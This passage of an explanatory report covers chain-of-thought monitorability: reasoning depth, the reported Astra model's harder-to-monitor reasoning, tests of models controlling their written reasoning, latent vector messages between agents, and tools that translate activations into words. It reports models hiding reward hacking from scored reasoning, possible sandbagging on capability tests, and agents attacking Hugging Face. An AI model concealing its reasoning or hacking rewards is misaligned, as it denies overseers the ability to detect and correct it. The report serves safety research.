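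The depth of open-source models has also grown slowly in recent years, even as they have become much more capable, because developers got the extra reasoning from longer written chains of thought. Even a doubling of depth is therefore significant, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that it equals years of ordinary growth.

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points in the calculation count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, revises a block of text over many passes. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the material it sends from one pass to the next is readable. If that material is not readable, the depth is roughly 48 times as great at the maximum of 48 passes, or about a third of that in normal use, when the model stops early.

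Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone. The other is to look at how developers trained the model. If it learned to produce text by imitating people, the text probably means roughly what people would mean by it, at least until other training pressures outweigh the imitation.

Sheffield and colleagues build on the second approach because a developer can apply it before spending money on training. They count a point as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and the developer has neither added new kinds of output nor changed the model to treat the output as another kind of data. Coconut fails this test because a vector can take values that no word has. A model that feeds back a blend of several words also fails, as does one that reasons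 in newly invented tokens, even though those tokens are as discrete as words.

Without the last condition, a developer could convert each hidden state into a long passage of English, convert the passage back into a vector, and claim that the model reasons in text. If the passage preserved the vector almost perfectly, the system would work just like Coconut, and training would have shaped the English to store numbers, regardless of its apparent meaning.

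The same rule does not count it against a model if ordinary training makes its text unreadable or unfaithful. For example, the jargon and emojis in the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 would not raise its depth. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a rule that depended on how the text turned out could not guide decisions beforehand. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can read what the model writes, or that the text is a faithful account of its reasoning.

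Depth also measures only the room a model has for reasoning, and a shallow model may use its layers better than a deep one. DeepMind's automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion were active at a time, and 11,268 for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of reasoning in a single pass that it used to write out, which removes some text without changing the model's depth.

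The measure also has technical flaws. Sheffield and colleagues consider the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro an artefact, because it comes from long chains of very small calculations that add little computation. They recommend tracking depth alongside direct tests of monitorability, and the events around Astra show why both are necessary.

### The Astra episode

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

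Others were nearly as alarmed. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They thought that if one leading company gained from looping, the others would probably follow and use more of it, until nobody could read the reasoning.

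Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of the computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and he promised more detail later. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results.

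His figure rules out the worst case, a model that reasons at length in the style of Coconut, which would be hundreds of times deeper than GPT-4. A model twice as deep as GPT-4 still has to write out most of a long piece of reasoning. But the figure allows a substantial change. In the worked example, running the middle 20 layers four times exactly doubles the depth. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-4 either.

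Direct tests of monitorability soon gave a clearer but worse picture. OpenAI had set out its approach to such tests in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which reported that watching a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In a typical test, researchers either add something to the model's prompt, such as a hint, or leave it out, and a second model, the monitor, has to tell from the chain of thought which they did. Other tests ask the monitor to work out which steps led to the answer, or whether the response has a certain property.

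The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent of positive cases and clears 95 percent of negative ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that flags everything catches every positive case but scores zero because it clears no negative ones.

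OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary, summarises the card's finding that monitoring the chain of thought was substantially less effective for Astra than for its predecessor, Sol. Astra could do much more than Sol without any written reasoning, and it had much more control over what it wrote. OpenAI attributed the decline to the model's greater capabilities. It said that neither recurrent depth nor any other change of architecture had caused the decline, and that the company had put no direct pressure on the chain of thought.

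According to the commentary, OpenAI overlooked another possibility, which is that Astra's training text may contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought, from which a model could learn how such monitoring works. Sheffield and colleagues regard the cause as unclear and think greater depth may have contributed significantly. OpenAI has far more information than its critics, but it also has an interest in an explanation that doesn't blame a design choice. Its explanation isn't much comfort in any case, because the company could stop using looping if that made Astra harder to monitor, but if greater capability did, every better model will bring the same problem.

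On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes. First, models had become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Second, better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had made them much smarter without any written reasoning. Third, reasoning had become mixed up with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI tries not to train the chain of thought directly, but it has to supervise messages, and the line between the two has blurred.

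When training scores a model's written reasoning, the model can become less likely to mention its cheating there. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google scored a model's reasoning in a small training run, separate from any released model, and tracked how often the model cheated the scoring system. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with cheating fell by 61 percent in its reasoning. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run that did not score the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

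Pachocki also wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more inclined to act as people intend. This may be true, but his essay describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether alignment training has worked. The harder Astra's reasoning is to monitor, the less evidence monitoring can provide that Astra is aligned.

### Doing without written reasoning and controlling it

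A model could evade a monitor that reads its written reasoning by working out what to do without writing anything relevant, or by writing something harmless while it works on something else. OpenAI tracks an ability related to each. The first is how well a model performs without a chain of thought, when it has to answer immediately. The second, controllability, is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request. These abilities might allow a model to hide its reasoning, but they don't show that it does.

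In March 2026, OpenAI reported reassuring results on controllability in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which covered 13 reasoning models and more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Compliance among frontier models ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 percent. The underlying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of a genetics problem that the model must reason about without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of that kind 5 percent of the time.

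The models usually understood what the researchers wanted. Many noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. An automated search found prompts that increased the models' control, but those prompts worked poorly on new types of instruction.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score by more than a factor of ten. Developers were relying on longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning to improve their models, so the trend seemed to favour monitoring. However, OpenAI warned that nobody knew why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

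Eight months later the company reached a gloomier conclusion. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November with Pachocki among its authors, examined how four parts of a model's development affect the two abilities:

- In pretraining, better prediction of text improved reasoning without a chain of thought.
- Some changes of architecture did the same.
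- Reinforcement learning could increase control over the chain of thought.
- Training on text written by other models could also increase that control.

OpenAI called the two abilities imperfect proxies, but concluded that together they indicate that scaling up models will make them harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The two studies reached opposite results on reinforcement learning, but they don't necessarily contradict each other, because the November study found that such training *can* increase control, not that it always does. The small model in the March study was trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about its wording brought no benefit. A frontier model is also trained on conversation, teamwork and tool use, where monitoring its wording does help. That skill might carry over to its private reasoning, as Pachocki's remark about blurred boundaries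 suggests. This explanation is plausible but not established. It suggests that the March result depends on particular training methods and is a poor basis for predicting how the next model will behave.

Not all models of that period scored low. Cheng reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its chain of thought, stronger than any current model. Nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when Google released the model. Gemini models in general, even weaker ones, had more control than OpenAI's. So a developer can unintentionally build a model with strong control over its chain of thought, and the 15.4 percent ceiling describes only the models that OpenAI tested.

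The November study also complicates OpenAI's account of Astra. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and an improvement in that ability was one of the two changes in Astra. OpenAI could still be right that looping made little difference in this model, where the company limited the depth, but architecture can't be dismissed as a cause in general.

Evidence from outside the companies supports the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and has tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

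### Does better prediction make models harder to monitor?

The finding about pretraining may be the most troublesome, because it concerns the basic aim of building a language model. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. If it improves to one-half, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better, and developers have spent years pushing the number down.

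draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that this work has a side effect. The post collects evidence that the lower a model's perplexity after pretraining, the more the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning. The author infers that improvements in perplexity make models harder to monitor, and adds that architectural changes such as looping can increase the effect.

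People often write down a result without the working. A timetable, for example, lists a departure at 14:40 and an arrival at 16:15 but not the sum that connects them. A model learning to predict the timetable scores better if it can do that sum in a single forward pass. Billions of such cases reward the model for doing in its layers the working that people did in their heads. This can happen without any change to the model's architecture or its opaque serial depth.

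However, the evidence is a correlation. Models with lower perplexity tend to be larger and newer, and to have learned from more and different text. Any of these differences could improve unwritten reasoning directly, in which case lower perplexity would only be a sign of the improvement. OpenAI's finding supports the argument, since OpenAI can compare its own models closely. To separate the effect of prediction from that of looping, a developer would need to compare a looped model with an ordinary one that predicts text equally well.

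A model's growing ability to reason without writing also doesn't necessarily make monitoring fail. Suppose a model used to need written reasoning for any task that takes a person more than two minutes, and now needs it only for tasks that take more than ten. A monitor can no longer read the reasoning for tasks between those limits, but the model must still write out its reasoning for a plan that would take a person a week. Results on circuit depth give some theoretical support for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems, so a model of limited depth could not solve them in one pass, however good its predictions became. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so an overseer can't use them to determine whether the barrier lies at ten minutes of human work or ten hours.

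Some misconduct needs very little planning. To fail a test of dangerous abilities on purpose, a model might only need to recognise the test and pick a wrong answer, which it may already be able to do in a single pass. Limits on depth offer little protection against such behaviour, and better prediction could weaken that protection further.

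## Messages sent between models as vectors

If a model can continue reasoning from its own vectors, a second model may be able to continue from them too. Developers already combine language models into teams, where one agent might plan and another might check the plan. Latent messages let these agents exchange vectors directly, without the sender writing out its internal state one token at a time or the receiver turning the words back into vectors.

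### What one model can send another

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys 18 methods, most of which send token embeddings, hidden states or KV-cache entries.

An embedding is the vector that a model looks up for a token before its first layer. A system called CIPHER sends a weighted average of embeddings, because the embedding of a single token would add nothing to the token itself. Suppose the sender gives "16" a probability of 0.8 as the next token and "15" a probability of 0.2. A text message would contain only "16". CIPHER sends 0.8 times the embedding of "16" plus 0.2 times the embedding of "15", which preserves some of the sender's uncertainty. The receiver's first layer processes the result as if it were the embedding of a single token.

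A hidden state comes from higher up in the model, after attention has mixed in the context. The hidden state for "16" might reflect that it is an arrival time and that the sender worked it out from a departure time. The receiver's bottom layer takes embeddings as input, so the hidden state must be converted first. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system called Interlat, which uses a small trained network, an adapter, to project one agent's hidden states into the next agent's input space.

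The KV cache is the most complete of the three formats, because it holds a key and a value for every token at every layer. The receiver attends to these entries as if it had computed them itself, so it can continue from where the sender stopped. The cache is also the most restrictive format, because its entries must fit the receiver's layers exactly.

### Handing a cache from one copy to another

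*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a handoff works between two copies of the same model. Suppose agent A has read a question about a train journey and written out its working, for a total of 500 tokens. Agent B has 40 tokens of instructions telling it to check the plan for mistakes.

B first processes its own instructions, which gives it 40 cache entries at each layer. The software then copies A's 500 entries at each layer into the same layer of B. B now has 540 entries per layer and can start writing. B can use the copied entries because the two agents have identical weights, so B would have computed much the same keys and values from the same text.

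Before B can use the entries, the software has to correct their positions. A's tokens had positions 1 to 500, but B's instructions already occupy positions 1 to 40. Most current models record a token's position by rotating its key. They treat the numbers in the key as pairs and turn each pair through an angle proportional to the position. If one pair turns 2 degrees per position, the key for A's tenth token has a rotation of 20 degrees in that pair. In B's cache that token belongs at position 50, with a rotation of 100 degrees, so the software turns the pair another 80 degrees. Every token from A moves 40 places, so the software adds the same 80 degrees to that pair in every key. The values don't encode position and need no change.

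Without this step, B's attention would treat the start of A's message as overlapping with B's own instructions. A system can also avoid this problem by putting A's cache first and numbering B's tokens from where it ends.

The result is close but not identical to what B would have had after reading A's text, because A computed its entries without seeing B's instructions. If B had read the 500 tokens itself, its entries for "16:15" could have reflected its instruction to look for mistakes. Jin and colleagues treat the two sets of entries as approximately equivalent and use only copies of the same model.

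Their own results are hard to reconcile with that assumption. They had a second copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, continue a worked solution with sentences from unrelated problems mixed in. With ten stray sentences, the receiver finished 47 percent of the problems when it got the solution as text and 93 percent when it got a cache. If a cache contains nearly the same information as the text, the gap must come from something else, such as how the model handles the two formats. A better score is therefore weak evidence that the receiver got a better message.

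### The size of the message and what a log shows

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. At each layer it stores keys and values for 8 attention heads, with 128 numbers per head, and each number takes 2 bytes. The cache for one token is therefore

36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes.

Its embeddings and hidden states are 4,096 numbers wide, or 8,192 bytes each. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes.

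| Form of the message | Per token | For 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text | about 4 bytes | about 2 KB |
| Embeddings, or hidden states from one layer | 8,192 bytes | about 4 MB |
| KV cache | 147,456 bytes | about 74 MB |

The cache is about 37,000 times the size of the text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes how it also grows as it passes along a chain of agents, because each agent adds its own entries. Engineers accept the size because copying numbers is quick, while generating each token takes a full pass through the model.

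An auditor reading a text log finds sentences such as "The train arrives at 16:15, so book the taxi for 16:30". A log of the cache contains about 37 million numbers, arranged by layer, head and token. The auditor can see which agent sent the message, when, and how many tokens it covers, but not what it is about. Doing anything more with the numbers requires the exact version of the model that produced them. The cache may also not have been saved, because storage is expensive. At 500 tokens each, 70,000 messages, about as many as OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face intrusion, would take up 140 MB as text and more than 5 terabytes as caches. Even a saved cache may differ from the one the sender produced, since someone could alter it on the way. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes watermarking caches for this reason.

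How much of the message an auditor can recover depends on how the cache was produced. In the handoff that Jin and colleagues describe, A wrote its reasoning as text before the software copied the cache. Anyone who kept that text could run it through the model and get the same cache, so the cache contains no information beyond what is in the text. If A reasoned in vectors instead, some of the cache entries don't correspond to any words, and an auditor who kept the prompts could recover only part of the message.

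### Why different models need a learned mapping

Two models that were trained separately use their vectors differently, even if the vectors are the same length. Suppose one model stores the hour in the first of two numbers and the minute in the second, while another does the reverse. If the first model sends (16, 15) to mean 16:15, the second will read it as 15:16. A mapping that swaps the numbers fixes this. In a real model, a piece of information is usually spread over many numbers, and nobody has a list of which number does what, so the mapping has to be learned from examples. The models may also have different numbers of layers and split text into tokens differently.

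*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) first checked that one model's cache can be mapped into another's. The raw caches of Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B lay far apart, but a small network learned to map the larger model's cache into the region the smaller model uses. The converted cache covered only part of that region, which suggests that each model represents some things the other does not.

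In the full system, both models read the same question. The software matches their tokens by converting each of the receiver's tokens to characters and splitting those characters with the sender's tokenizer. It pairs the models' layers in order, starting from the last layer of each. For each pair, a trained network called a fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A gate at each layer can switch this addition off. Training adjusts only the fuser to improve the receiver's next-token predictions, and leaves both language models unchanged.

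The receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, answered 35.5 percent of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test by itself, 41.0 percent when the sender, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote it an analysis, and 42.9 percent with the fused cache. Each question took about 1.6 seconds in total with the written analysis and about 0.4 seconds with the fused cache, mostly because the sender did not have to write 80 tokens.

However, the receiver still needs its own cache. When the researchers replaced it with the converted one, average accuracy over four tests was 20.7 percent, less than half the accuracy from fusing the two. On one science test, the receiver scored 39.2 percent alone, 50.6 percent with a second copy of itself as the sender, and 52.6 percent with a different model as the sender. So most of the improvement on that test didn't require another model's knowledge. Some of it may have come from training the fuser, which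 has 478 million adjustable parameters, compared with 596 million in the receiver.

Each fuser serves one sender and one receiver, so ten models that all needed to reach each other would need 90 fusers, while models communicating in text need none. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids training by blending the caches of two models directly, but the caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only Qwen3 models that share a tokenizer. For now, copies of one model are the easiest to connect this way.

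### LatentMAS

LatentMAS, the best-known system of this kind, combines latent reasoning with latent messages. Zou, Qiu and colleagues introduced it in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, first released in November 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

In LatentMAS, each agent reads its instructions and the question, then takes a few dozen latent steps like Coconut's. Unlike Coconut, these models were not trained to take their own hidden states as input, so the system first multiplies each hidden state by a fixed matrix that brings it closer to an ordinary embedding. LatentMAS computes this matrix from the model's existing weights, so it needs no training. The agent then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text.

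The researchers tested two kinds of team. In one, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. In the other, specialists in mathematics, science and code each work on the question, and a summariser combines their work. They ran three Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They compared LatentMAS with a single model that writes out its reasoning and with the same teams exchanging text.

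The abstract reports up to 14.6 percent higher accuracy, 70.8 to 83.7 percent fewer output tokens, and answers 4 to 4.3 times as fast. The savings in tokens and time are relative to teams that exchange text, but the 14.6 percent is the four-agent sequence's average gain over a single model. Compared with teams that exchange text, the average accuracy gains were 2.8 percent for the sequence and 4.6 percent for the specialists.

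The accuracy gains look even smaller in percentage points, presumably because the paper averages relative improvements. Averaged over the paper's main results for the sequence, LatentMAS scored about 8 points higher than a single model and about 1.5 points higher than the text-based team. Some individual results also rest on very few questions. For example, Qwen3-8B went from 53.3 to 56.7 percent on a 30-problem mathematics competition, which is one more problem.

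Most of the gain in accuracy comes from having a team, and latent messages mainly make the team faster. On medical exam questions, for instance, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0 percent alone, 75.0 percent in a text-based team and 75.3 percent with LatentMAS. LatentMAS took 928 seconds to complete the test, compared with 1,923 for the text-based team and 476 for the single model.

Zou and colleagues credit the results to a lossless exchange of latent thoughts. They prove that a receiver given the cache behaves as if it had received the sender's outputs directly, but the proof doesn't show that the receiver needs any of what it gets.

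### Sending the wrong message on purpose

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (August 2026), Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested whether it matters which cache a receiver gets. They ran LatentMAS as released, but intercepted the cache just before the receiver used it. In some runs the receiver got the right cache, and in others it got one that the sender had produced for a different question in the same batch of 20. Everything else stayed the same, including the receiver's instructions and the question it had to answer.

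The swapped cache is a better control than an empty one. It has the right size and the normal statistical pattern, and across the batch the receiver gets the same set of caches, each paired with the wrong question. If accuracy falls, it must be because the content no longer fits the question. The auditors also tried caches filled with zeros and caches filled with random numbers scaled to match the real ones.

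A lack of effect could mean that the receiver didn't need the message or that the channel doesn't work. To tell these apart, the auditors built a second test in which only the sender had the facts. The sender saw four made-up statements, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given word. The software generated the names on the spot, so the receiver could not have learned them in training.

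The results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages of correct answers, were as follows:

| Test | Right cache | Cache from another question | Zeros | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only the sender has | 100 | 11.1 | 1.8 | not tested |
| School mathematics | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| School science | 96.6 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| Medical exam questions | 75.2 | 74.8 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

When only the sender had the facts, the receiver got all 1,500 answers right with the correct cache. When the sender had seen a list that didn't contain the answer, the receiver got about a quarter right, roughly what guessing would give. With a cache from another question, it did worse than guessing, because about 64 percent of its answers were the correct answer to that other question. Four other models showed the same pattern, though one of them, Mistral-Nemo-12B, got only about 85 percent right with the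 correct cache.

On the ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver was given the question, it did about as well with the wrong cache as with the right one. Across seven combinations of Qwen model and benchmark, using the right cache instead of the wrong one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.5 points. Only the largest difference, for Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, was statistically distinguishable from zero. Random caches cut accuracy to almost zero, so the receiver's answers did depend on the cache.

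The medical questions show that a message can help even when its content is irrelevant. The right cache raised accuracy by 11 points over no cache, and a cache about a different patient raised it by 10.6. Formatting explains part of the gain. Without a cache, the receiver failed to give its answer in a usable form 554 times out of 2,500, compared with 34 with the right cache. Seeing any earlier work from the team seems to have taught it the format.

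The auditors also tested two other released systems with facts that only the sender had. KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, recovered about a tenth of the effect found with LatentMAS. With Cache-to-Cache, the auditors could not detect any difference between the right cache and the wrong one, even though the same receiver answered almost perfectly when it got the facts as text. A message of many megabytes can therefore fail to deliver a fact that fits in one short sentence. This result doesn't overturn the Cache-to-Cache paper's benchmark results, because the auditors tested one pair of models, larger than most of those in that paper.

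### How much the agents really communicate

The audit does not rule out some real communication on ordinary tasks. It showed that the value of the right cache was less than 2.8 points for all seven Qwen results, a limit taken from the 2.8 percent gain Zou and colleagues reported. In percentage points that gain was closer to 1.5, and three of the seven results are too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. For Mistral-Nemo, the audit found no advantage but could not establish the 2.8-point limit. It also left out the programming benchmarks, where LatentMAS had some of its largest gains over text, because those tests had too few questions for the audit's method.

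Results may differ on harder problems. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports a similar audit that included competition mathematics. LatentMAS raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points. A message from another problem produced 8.3 of those points, and the remaining 6.7 depended on having the right message. With Qwen3-8B, the right message accounted for only 1.9 of 10 points. These results come from 60 and 40 problems, with a single run each, so the uncertainty is wide. For Qwen3-4B, the plausible range for the gain due to content is 0.4 to 12.5 points.

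The agents may have gotten perfect scores on private facts without exchanging thoughts, because the cache contains entries for the text the sender read, which included those facts, as well as for its latent steps. When Cheng and colleagues used a LatentMAS setting that discards the text entries and keeps only the latest latent steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5 percent whether the cache was right or wrong. Most of the answers were also unusable, so this is not a clean test, but the result is consistent with the receiver looking up the facts in the sender's prompt. An overseer can read that prompt too, if someone has kept it.

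A high benchmark score from a latent team is therefore poor evidence that its agents are exchanging much information. It also doesn't show that the channel is harmless, because the benchmarks give every agent the same question, while agents doing real work usually know different things. For example, one has read the files and another has run the program. Cheng and colleagues mention a design for diagnosing rare diseases in which hospitals keep their records private and their agents exchange cache entries. That design is much closer to the test with private facts, where the answer depended on the content of the message.

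The essay *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* raises the concern that a harmful plan formed in one agent's latent reasoning could pass unseen to the next and grow as agents keep handing it on. Nobody has shown this happening. The audit does show that a receiver with no other information will follow a misleading cache. When the auditors also gave the receiver the correct facts as text, it again answered every question correctly despite the misleading cache. Text could therefore protect a receiver from a misleading latent message, at least when the text states the answer outright. A plan is harder to check than a fact, and there may be no correct version to compare it with.

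LatentMAS also did not train its channel for communication. Interlat trains its receiver to distinguish messages that match the task from messages that don't. Cheng and colleagues expect the right content to matter most in systems trained to communicate, and a developer who wants a better channel has good reason to train one. The small effects in the Qwen results are therefore a poor guide to later systems.

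### Use outside experiments

Public evidence of latent messages between agents comes from research, mostly on open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned about neuralese but, as Scribner pointed out, did not specify which agents were already using it or how widespread it was. Researchers had seen neuralese in controlled experiments.

Companies routinely store and reuse KV caches to save computation. A service might process a long document once, then use the cache to answer many questions about it. A system called DroidSpeak extends this to different fine-tuned versions of one model. Liu distinguishes such reuse from latent messages meant to improve collaboration. The distinction matters to an overseer because a reused cache normally comes from text that still exists. But both uses rely on the same infrastructure for moving caches, so a company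 that has it would need to add little to let its agents send latent messages.

Companies that rent a model over the internet usually get only text from it, and agents built on different companies' models have no shared format for vectors. The most likely early user is therefore a developer running many copies of its own model on its own computers, since identical copies need no mapping between their vectors. The essay on latent misalignment predicts that leading companies will almost certainly adopt the technique if its gains are as large as claimed. The gains in accuracy over text-based teams are small, but a fourfold increase in speed could be enough reason to adopt it. Outsiders would see only the last agent's text, so they might be unable to tell that a company had switched to vectors.

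## Translating vectors into words

An overseer who has saved a latent message, or the vectors from a model's latent reasoning, still has only numbers. An activation translator is a model or procedure that describes in words what those numbers contain. Early translators picked a phrase from a fixed list, while the newest write several sentences about a single activation. A translator can write just as fluently about things the activation does not contain as about things it does.

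### Matching a message to a human phrase

In 2017, Andreas and colleagues had no paired sentences for learning to translate neuralese, because nobody speaks both neuralese and English. Instead, they matched vectors to phrases that would give a listener similar beliefs about what the speaker had seen.

Suppose an agent sees a red, blue or green ball, each equally likely, and sends a vector. If the agent is eight times as likely to send that vector for the red ball as for either of the others, a listener should give the three balls probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Records of people playing the same game show what a listener should believe after hearing each phrase. "Red" might give probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1, and "blue" might give 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

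The KL divergence, which also appears in the penalty for leaving human language, measures how far each phrase's beliefs are from the vector's:

- "red": 0.8 ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.10) ≈ 0.01
- "blue": 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 1.46

These figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. "Red" has the smaller divergence, so it is the better translation.

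The example covers one situation. The paper's full criterion averages over many:

q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z, x) ‖ β(z′, x))]

Here z is the vector, z′ is the phrase, x is what the listener can see, and β is the listener's resulting belief about what the speaker sees. The average is necessary because a message can convey different things in different situations, as "the left one" does. It gives most weight to situations where speakers would likely use both messages.

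Andreas and colleagues give an example of how matching messages by the actions they lead to, an alternative to their own method, can produce a wrong translation. A speaker says "hexagon" to a listener whose language has only two words for shapes, "few" and "many", which refer to the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size, and "few" is the only word certain to make the listener pull it correctly. Matching by actions would therefore translate "hexagon" as "few".

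Matching by beliefs also limits the loss in performance. For an idealised one-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that translation lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most √(2D), where D is the divergence. This bound is about 0.15 for "red" and 1.7 for "blue". The bound for "blue" is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the first, the speaker had to identify one of two colours, and in the second, one of two bird photographs. The third was the driving game with two cars. A simulated human listener, which agreed with real people 77 to 83 percent of the time, read each translation and chose which of two situations the speaker had been in. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The "most common phrase" is the one that best matched the situations in which the agent sent the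 vector.

| Game | Random phrase | Most common phrase | Phrase with the same beliefs | Messages from people, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50 | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Birds | 50 | 57 | 75 | 77 |
| Driving | 50 | 45 | 57 | 77 |

On colours, translated messages worked slightly better than human ones, probably because the agents had found a better way to tell colours apart. On driving, the translations were barely better than guessing.

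The method also needs a list of situations the message could be about and a list of phrases to choose from. In the bird example, the phrase list held the 50 most common two-word phrases in people's descriptions. Nobody could write such lists for an agent that is criticising a plan or debugging a program. Language models can write about almost anything, so later researchers used them as translators.

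### From word lists to answers

A language model already has a way to turn vectors into words. After the top layer, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this matrix to an activation from a lower layer, as if the model had to stop there and answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes it as

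top-k(W · norm(h)),

where h is the activation, norm is the model's final rescaling step, W is the matrix, and k is the number of tokens to list, commonly 30.

For the train that leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, the list at a middle layer might contain "16", "15" and "hour". The "15" could be the minutes in 16:15, the hour in the intermediate result 15:40, or a wrong answer that the model has not yet discarded. A reader can't tell which from a list of single tokens.

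*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases by scoring candidates against an activation. It includes a check that keeps the same candidates but swaps in a different activation. If the ranking stayed the same, it would reflect the candidates and not the activation.

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, describes an activation in whole sentences by inserting it into another prompt. For example, one can write "Describe X in one sentence" and replace the vector for X with an activation from the train question. The model then continues as if X were an ordinary word. This takes no training, but the model has to read a middle-layer activation where it has only ever received word embeddings. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that ordinary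 models can do this to some extent, and that training them for the task works substantially better.

LatentQA, introduced by Pan and co-authors, trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations in which researchers gave the assistant an instruction, so they know the right answers. In one conversation, they told the assistant to build a paradox out of quantum mechanics. The model being trained receives an activation from that conversation, is asked how the assistant engages the user, and has to answer that the assistant presents logical paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

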